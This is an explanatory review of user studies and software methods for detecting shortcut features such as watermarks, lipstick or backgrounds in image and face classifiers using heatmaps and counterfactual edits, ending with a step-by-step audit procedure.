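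None of the six methods helped in another task, where the classifier often confused two species of fox. Colin and colleagues suspected that the highlighted regions looked too similar in the two species for people to see what mattered. Across their three tasks, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked more alike, but the tasks also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the pattern holds for faces, a heatmap should help people notice a watermark but do little to help them tell a classifier that uses lip corners from one that uses lipstick.

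Good deletion scores didn't predict which heatmaps would help people. In the two tasks where heatmaps were useful, some of the methods with the best scores helped least.

### Guessing ages with the wrong heatmap

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, ran a randomised trial with 1,058 people and real faces. The participants guessed people's ages from photographs, in most groups with a neural network's estimate beside the picture. Three of the groups also saw a heatmap, but it came from a different source in each:

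- One group saw heatmaps of the network that made the estimates. These mainly marked the areas around the eyes and lines on the face.
- Another saw heatmaps of a network with a planted shortcut. In its training photographs, the researchers had made the background brighter the older the person was. These heatmaps often marked the background as well as the face.
- A third saw random blobs near the edge of the photograph, away from the face.

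All three groups saw estimates from the same accurate network, so only the heatmaps differed. The table also shows participants' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, of how easy to understand and how reasonable the heatmaps were.

| What people saw | Average error in years | Rating of the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | |
| Network's estimate | 8.4 | |
| Estimate and the network's own heatmap | 8.0 | 5.37 |
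| Estimate and the shortcut network's heatmap | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Estimate and random blobs | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The estimates made people more accurate, but adding heatmaps from any source had no significant effect. Each group had about 83 people making ten guesses each, enough to detect a one-year difference 93% of the time. The trial could easily have missed a half-year difference.

Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's age guesses were to the network's estimates. None of the heatmaps significantly changed trust compared with showing the estimate alone. But the data are also compatible with the random blobs pushing people's guesses up to 1.48 years further from the estimates, which would be a substantial loss of trust.

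Some participants noticed that something was wrong. One wrote that the highlights were "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another thought the network had done a poor job of recognising faces but went along with its estimates because they sounded mostly right. That was sensible, since the estimates came from an accurate network and the researchers paid a bonus for accurate guesses, not for reporting a strange heatmap. The trial shows that people with another task may ignore a warning sign, but it didn't test whether they could find a shortcut if they tried. The rating question was also ambiguous, because a blob on a wall can be easy to understand and still unreasonable.

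The heatmaps came from integrated gradients, which marks scattered pixels. In the 2020 experiment with dogs on bamboo, this was the method for which people rated the normal and biased networks the same. LIME's solid patches might have made a highlighted wall harder to overlook.

### Planted biases in synthetic animals

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked people to find biases in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*. They created Two4Two, a program that draws two kinds of abstract animal made of blocks. The two kinds differ in leg position. For the study, they also made colour a clue to the kind of animal when the leg position was ambiguous, and made the shape of the blocks vary with leg position.

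Because the program can change one attribute at a time, the researchers could measure how much each attribute affected their network's answer. Changing the legs flipped the answer in 42% of pictures, changing the colour in 7%, and changing the block shape in 4%. Changing the background flipped it in 2.6%, but in no consistent direction.

Participants saw one of three explanations and marked five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network. The simplest was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by the network's score. The second showed counterfactuals, which were rows of pictures in which an animal gradually changed as the network's score moved from one kind of animal to the other. The third showed "concepts", which were groups of pictures with highlighted regions that produced a similar pattern inside the network. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the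 192 people whose responses the researchers analysed.

| Explanation | All five attributes | Legs | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted pictures | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 95.8 |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 |

The sorted pictures did about as well overall as the counterfactuals, even though they require only the network's scores. Counterfactuals made the colour bias easier to find but also led to more false alarms about the background, which changed slightly in the generated pictures.

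People shown concepts did worse than chance. Four out of five called the background relevant. Many had expected the highlighting to cover all of a relevant feature and nothing else. It often covered the whole animal, so they were unsure whether colour, shape or position mattered.

People would face the same puzzle with an ordinary heatmap, but Sixt and colleagues didn't test one. They gave the animals overlapping features because heatmaps handle such features poorly, and they compare this overlap to that of race and gender in face datasets. Lipstick and the curve of the lips overlap in the same way. However, part of the poor result may be specific to the concepts tested, since these were only weakly correlated with the network's score.

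Some participants reasoned in their written answers that if colour mattered, every animal of one kind would have the same colour, and most of them missed the colour bias. Real shortcuts usually have exceptions too. Many happy faces show no teeth, for example, so an auditor who expected teeth in every one would wrongly dismiss the suspicion that the classifier relies on teeth.

### Heatmaps and facial muscles

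In *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*, Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested LIME, among other methods, on 280 lay people. Their classifier recognised facial expressions and had no planted shortcut. For each of 28 faces, participants said which emotion they saw and which one they thought the classifier would report. The classifier misclassified half of the faces.

One group saw no explanations, and three saw heatmaps from LIME, SHAP or plain gradients. The other three saw the facial muscle movements that software had detected, outlined on the face, listed in words such as "lips part", or shown both ways.

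LIME and the other explanations without words did not significantly improve people's predictions of the classifier's answers, but the written descriptions did, with or without the outlines.

The researchers called trust appropriate when people expected the classifier to agree with them on faces it got right and to disagree on faces it got wrong. Someone who always expected agreement would score 50%. All three versions of the muscle descriptions did better than no explanation on this measure, and the outlines alone also beat LIME, SHAP and plain gradients. People's ratings of their own trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.

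The comparison favours the muscle descriptions because the software that detects the movements takes the classifier's emotion scores as part of its input, and participants could see its output while they made their predictions. A description could therefore reveal the classifier's answer without explaining how the classifier reached it, including whether it used a shortcut. Colin and colleagues hid their heatmaps during the test to prevent this.

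The descriptions also list what is happening in the face, not what the classifier relied on. If a classifier reported "happy" because of a watermark, the description might still mention raised lip corners, and people would overestimate how well they understood the classifier.

*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) describes software that draws a simple sketch of the face instead of a heatmap. People interpreted the sketches faster than heatmaps, but the sketches have a similar weakness. The software adjusts each one to resemble both the photograph and the predicted label, so a sketch for "happy" may look happy even if the classifier used something else.

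### Different tasks and a missing experiment

These studies gave people quite different jobs and different amounts of preparation.

| Study | Preparation | Task | Shortcut in the classifier | Heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | A graduate course in machine learning | Say whether to trust the classifier and how it decides | Snow | LIME |
| Colin and colleagues | 15 example photographs over three rounds | Predict the classifier's answers | Background | Six methods, not LIME or RISE |
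| Chu and colleagues | A short guide to heatmaps | Guess ages | None planted in the network that made the estimates | Integrated gradients |
| Sixt and colleagues | Three videos with comprehension tests | Mark relevant attributes | Colour and block shape | None |
| Nahulanthran and colleagues | 14 example faces | Name the emotion and predict the classifier's answer | None planted | LIME, SHAP and plain gradients |

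How much heatmaps help people seems to depend heavily on the task. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of people using heatmaps and found the most consistent benefits when people had to find a classifier's bugs or biases. Heatmaps rarely helped people classify the images themselves, and guessing ages is closer to classifying images than to finding bugs.

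This is the best general evidence that heatmaps help people find shortcuts, but it needs to be qualified. The studies behind it include the husky experiment, which had no control group, and the 200-person study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which people who saw heatmaps did not fully reject a biased network. Müller also describes a study in which heatmaps helped people recognise that a classifier used an artefact but were less helpful for establishing that it didn't, which is a problem for an auditor who hopes to rule out a shortcut. In another study, professional developers tended to stop searching once they had found one apparent problem.

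Asking people whether they would recommend a classifier can also understate what they noticed. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people judged a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Asking directly what the classifier relies on avoids this problem.

No published study appears to have tested whether people can find a hidden shortcut in a face classifier from LIME or RISE heatmaps. The husky experiment used LIME on a classifier with a shortcut, but the images showed animals. The expression study applied LIME to faces without planting a shortcut. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a study in which 100 online workers judged explanations of a classifier trained with and without gender bias, but for that part they saw written reports instead of heatmaps. LIME appears in only about seven of the 68 studies Müller reviewed, and RISE appears in fewer, if any.

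The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could train two smile classifiers, one that relies on visible teeth and one that doesn't. They could then give each participant LIME heatmaps, control maps or no heatmaps for one of the classifiers, and ask what it uses. If 40% of people named teeth without a heatmap and 60% did with LIME, the researchers would need just under 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas the husky experiment had 27 people in total.

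## Other ways of finding the same shortcuts

An auditor who looks at heatmaps one at a time has to remember what dozens of them had in common, then guess which cue in the highlighted region matters. Software can help find the common patterns by pooling the maps. It can also test a suspected cue by changing it in the photograph and checking whether the prediction changes.

### Pooling heatmaps by facial region

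In *FaceX*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) trained a gender classifier on CelebA photographs in which 99% of the women wore lipstick and 99% of the men did not. Their Grad-CAM maps of six random faces marked the mouth inconsistently, so someone who looked at only two or three could have missed the problem.

Their software, FaceX, pools the maps of a whole test set. It divides each photograph into 19 regions, such as hair, nose, upper lip, eyeglasses and background, using outlines from people or from a network that labels the parts of a face. For each region it calculates

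importance = sum of the heatmap values in the region / number of pixels in the region

and averages this over all the photographs that contain the region. For the lipstick classifier, the lips came first.

FaceX also shows the small square patches with the highest heatmap values in each region, which hint at what in the region matters. These patches are most informative when the test photographs are balanced, as they were in this experiment. If half the women wear lipstick and all 20 top patches show it, that is unlikely to be chance. But if nearly all the women wear it, a classifier that used only the shape of the lips would produce much the same patches.

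To use FaceX, the auditor must list regions but doesn't have to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand. The list limits what FaceX can find. If a watermark in the background covers 1% of the picture and the background covers 40%, even a heatmap that marks only the watermark gives the background an importance of 0.025.

Sarridis and colleagues trained 12 classifiers for gender or age, each with one planted correlation, and the region with the planted cue ranked 2.25 out of 19 on average. For comparison, they also ranked the regions for a gender classifier trained on CelebA without any added correlation and for one trained on FairFace, a dataset balanced by gender and race.

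| Region | Gender classifier with a planted shortcut in this region | Ordinary CelebA classifier | FairFace classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lips (lipstick) | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Necklace | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Hair (blond) | 3 | 18 | 16 |
| Earrings | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The results for lips and hair are encouraging because their ranks depend heavily on the training data. But earrings rank slightly higher in the FairFace classifier than in the one trained with the planted earring correlation. This could be a false alarm, an unplanned shortcut in the FairFace classifier, or a sign that the other classifier never learned to use earrings. Sarridis and colleagues acknowledge that a network need not rely on a planted correlation, and they did not edit the faces to find out whether this one did. FaceX accepts any kind of heatmap, but they tested it only with Grad-CAM.

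When the researchers planted two correlations at once, one region ranked first in 11 of 12 classifiers, while the other had an average rank of 6.67. They suspect that the networks mostly learned the easier cue. A developer who removes one shortcut should repeat the audit, because the retrained network may learn the other.

### Shortcuts in a small share of the photographs

Averaging over all photographs can hide a rare cue, such as the sticker in the earlier example. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) avoids this with segment attribution tables. A segmentation model finds named parts in each picture, and the software records each part's average heatmap value. One version of the table averages each part only over the pictures in which it appears, so pictures without the sticker don't lower its average. The table also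 doesn't depend on where the part is in the picture.

They tested the tables on photographs of horses and zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once 15% of the zebra training pictures had one. Accuracy hardly differed between marked and unmarked test pictures until that share passed 25%. The gap was 3.6 percentage points at that point and grew to 50 with more watermarks.

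The tables thus gave an earlier warning than accuracy, but only because the researchers had included "watermark" among the 12 names they gave the segmentation model. Every picture they used to make the tables also had a watermark. An auditor with a typical test set would have far fewer watermarked examples and might not think to include "watermark" among the names.

Hinns and Martens say their tables work with LIME maps, but they tested them with other methods and not on human faces. For faces, an auditor could list "teeth" and "lips" as separate parts, but RISE's grid is so coarse that its maps would still rarely separate the two.

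### Comparing a classifier with a gender classifier

Another approach is to compare the classifier's heatmaps with those of a network that predicts the suspected cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called OSCAR, which uses three networks. The first is the classifier under test, which might detect blond hair. The second is trained for the same task on photographs balanced by gender, and the third predicts gender.

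OSCAR divides aligned photographs into a grid, ranks the cells by importance in each photograph, and takes each cell's median rank. This gives one ranking per network. It then calculates

ρ = correlation between e₁ and e₂

where e₁ is the part of the tested classifier's ranking that the balanced classifier's ranking does not predict, and e₂ is the same for the gender classifier. Two face networks may both favour the centre of the picture, and subtracting the balanced classifier's ranking removes much of that shared habit. It works like a control map.

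The researchers trained hair-colour classifiers on 10,000 CelebA photographs that included only 25 blond men and 25 women without blond hair. With Grad-CAM maps, ρ was 0.96 for one type of network and 0.85 for another. As they added more photographs from these two groups, ρ fell below zero, and the regions that contributed most moved from the lower face towards the hair.

To test whether those regions mattered, they also turned down the signals inside each network from regions linked to gender and turned up those from regions linked to hair colour. In one network, accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender rose from 21% to 75%, but stayed at 21% on average when they made the adjustments in the wrong places. In the other network, it rose from 17% to 38%, compared with 27% for misplaced adjustments. This is better evidence than a heatmap alone, although they used labelled test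 photographs to choose the strength of the adjustments.

OSCAR needs a suspected attribute, labels for it, and two extra networks. With those labels, an auditor could reveal the problem without heatmaps by counting the errors on blond men, but OSCAR also shows where in the image the shortcut is.

### Hair colour beyond the correlation with gender

Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, compare heatmaps both with outlines of facial features and with each other. They scale each map so that its values add up to 1, then calculate

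score = Σ ab / Σ ((a + b) / 2)²

where a and b are the two maps' values at the same pixel. Identical maps score 1, and maps that don't overlap score 0.

The first test of the measure used pictures of birds pasted onto land or water. As the share of training birds on the matching background rose from 50% to 100%, the score comparing the heatmap with the bird's outline fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell from 81% to 21%.

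On CelebA, the Grad-CAM maps for each label were compared with those for "male". The maps for "wearing lipstick" scored 0.94, the highest of any label, and marked the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth. Even the lowest score, for "black hair", was 0.63, so a fairly high score is normal for any two labels.

A high score can also be a false positive. Eyeglasses scored 0.86, although the label correlates only weakly with gender. To investigate, Serianni and colleagues trained separate gender classifiers on people with and without glasses. For people with glasses, the gender maps mainly marked the mouth instead of the eyes, which suggests that the original networks had used different cues in the same place. They recognise this as a weakness of their measure.

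Blond hair and wavy hair correlate about equally strongly with gender, and their scores were 0.72 and 0.65 respectively. When the researchers retrained the networks on samples in which the correlation ranged from −0.5 to −0.1, the wavy-hair score fell as the correlation weakened, but the blond-hair score did not change. They conclude that an unlabelled feature might link blond hair to gender, in which case balancing the two labels would not remove the bias.

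There are other possible explanations. Networks may look at the face for legitimate evidence of hair colour, such as the eyebrows, whatever the gender balance. The measure may also be too insensitive. Achara and colleagues found that the plain similarity between hair and gender rankings responded much less to rebalancing than ρ did. But the score did respond for wavy hair, so insensitivity can't fully explain the result. The researchers could have tested for a hidden feature by editing possible features such as hair length, but they did not alter any faces.

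### Clustering heatmaps with SpRAy

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) does not require a list of regions or a suspected attribute. It sorts heatmaps into groups, in the hope that each group reflects a different way of reaching a decision:

1. Make a heatmap of every photograph.
2. Score the similarity of each pair of maps, for example as exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is the distance between the maps and σ sets how quickly similarity fades. Ignore pairs that are not close neighbours.
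3. Use these scores to place each map as a point in a space with few dimensions, so that similar maps end up close together.
4. Find clusters of points, and look at the photographs in each one.

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on their watermarked CelebA faces. In one version of the dataset, the watermark was bold on 490 of 500 smiling faces and faint on 490 of 500 unsmiling ones. The classifier was only 51% accurate on a balanced test set, so it relied almost entirely on the watermark.

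Their clusters included 13 of the 20 exceptions, meaning smiling faces with a faint watermark or unsmiling faces with a bold one, but also wrongly included 29 other photographs. They could not find any usable clusters in a second version, where half the unsmiling faces had a bold watermark and nearly all the smiling faces had a faint one.

SpRAy also failed on both versions of a hair-colour dataset in which blond hair was confounded with gender. The maps often clustered by background colour instead. Delzer and Bender suspect that the background happened to correlate with hair colour in their small sample. If so, SpRAy pointed to a shortcut that nobody had planted, but Delzer and Bender did not test whether the classifier used it.

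These tests were deliberately hard: they used very few exceptions and a watermark that varied in strength. They also measured whether SpRAy could sort photographs accurately enough for retraining, while an auditor who only wants to notice a watermark can tolerate more sorting errors. But the researchers had to try many settings even though they knew what they were looking for. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they picked clusters by eye, and they doubt someone who lacked their knowledge could have found the same ones.

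The watermark was always in the same corner, which should have made clustering easier. Hinns and Martens argue, without testing it, that a watermark in varying positions would split into several clusters. LIME may make clustering harder too, because its superpixels differ from face to face even when the classifier uses the same cue. Delzer and Bender did not use LIME or RISE.

### Counterfactual edits

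A counterfactual edit changes one feature and leaves the rest of the face alone, so it can separate lipstick from the lips beneath it, which none of the pooled maps can do reliably. If a smile classifier's score rises when the edit adds lipstick to an unsmiling mouth, the shape of the lips can't be the reason. To test for teeth, the edit would close the lips over them while keeping the corners of the mouth turned up.

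Software usually makes these edits with a generator, a network that has learned to produce realistic faces. An auditor can choose the feature to edit or let the software search for one. The search looks for a new picture x′ that minimises

distance(x, x′), provided that the prediction flips and x′ is still a realistic picture

where x is the original. The search needs no suspected cue, but someone has to recognise what changed.

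Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, ran such searches on CelebA classifiers. For one smiling face, their method could change the prediction to "not smiling" either by covering the smile with heavy make-up or by drawing a black outline around the face without touching the smile. For a blond-hair classifier, either darkening the hair or changing male and female features could flip the prediction. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often each cue matters.

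An edit can also flip a prediction by adding faint pixel patterns that exploit a quirk of one network. Bender and colleagues checked for this by testing whether each edit also flipped the prediction of a second network trained to imitate the first. On a smile classifier with a planted copyright tag, an older method, DiME, flipped the prediction for 88.5% of the pictures, but only 12.4% of those edits worked on the second network. Their own method flipped 94%, and all of its edits also worked on the second network. Part of that advantage may come from the test, because their method searches for edits using another imitation of the same classifier.

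The reproducibility study allows a rough comparison with SpRAy on the same hair-colour classifiers. Delzer and Bender edited pictures so that the prediction flipped, then used a network trained on balanced data, in place of a human expert, to judge whether the hair colour had really changed. If it had not, they added the edited picture to the training set with its original label. Retraining on these pictures raised average accuracy over the four combinations of hair colour and gender from 73% to 79% in one version of the dataset and from 76% to 87% in the other. The edits evidently contained useful information about the shortcut where SpRAy's clusters were unusable. Bender helped develop this editing method, so a test by an unconnected group would be valuable.

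#### Biases in the generator

The generator also learns from photographs and can pick up the same correlations as the classifier. If most women in its training data wear lipstick and most men don't, adding lipstick to a face may also narrow the jaw, smooth the skin or widen the smile. The smile score might then rise because the mouth changed shape, and the auditor would wrongly attribute the rise to the lipstick. Delzer and Bender trained their generator on the same skewed photographs as the classifier, which makes this error more likely.

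A generator can also cause a shortcut to be missed. If its training data included very few men with lipstick, it may produce lipstick that is too faint or unrealistic to affect the classifier's output. Even small unintended changes to an image can cause false alarms, as they did in the study with synthetic animals.

Several checks reduce these risks. The auditor can pass each face through the generator without an edit and see whether the score changes. They can also paste only the edited lips back into the original photograph, so that the rest of the face stays the same. They can make a comparison edit, such as reddening the chin by the same amount, to see how the classifier reacts to an irrelevant change. It also helps to have people compare the edited faces with the originals, because a bigger smile is easy to see when they look for it.

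### From a heatmap to a test

An auditor can use LIME or RISE to identify a spurious feature the classifier may rely on, then edit that feature in pictures to test whether it does. The time estimates below assume a classifier that handles 500 pictures a second and an existing face generator that takes ten seconds per picture.

1. **Make the heatmaps.** Choose 100 photographs, including some that the classifier gets wrong, and run LIME on each with two different fills. At 1,000 masked copies per map, this takes 200,000 queries, or about seven minutes. RISE with 4,000 masks takes 800,000 queries, or about 27 minutes.
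2. **List the suspects.** Average the maps by facial region, counting only the photographs that contain the region, and keep the corners of the picture separate from the rest of the background. For each prominent region, write down every cue it contains. For the mouth, these include the lip corners, teeth and lipstick. This needs 100 runs of a face-labelling network and perhaps an hour of someone's time.
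3. **Edit one suspect.** Take 200 new photographs and make three versions of each: one with the suspected cue changed, one with a comparison edit, and one that has passed through the generator unedited. The 600 pictures take about 100 minutes to generate, and checking them by eye may take as long again.
4. **Read the predictions.** Run the classifier on the originals and the edited pictures, which takes 800 queries, or less than two seconds. If lipstick flips 30 of the 200 predictions and the comparison edit flips six, chance is a very unlikely explanation.
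5. **Reverse the edit.** Add the cue to unsmiling faces and remove it from smiling ones, because removal alone would miss a classifier that accepts a smile OR lipstick. If step 3 covered just one direction, this doubles its cost.

Each additional suspected feature requires another round of edits. An auditor who already suspects that the classifier relies on lipstick can skip the first two steps, which use almost all of the classifier queries.
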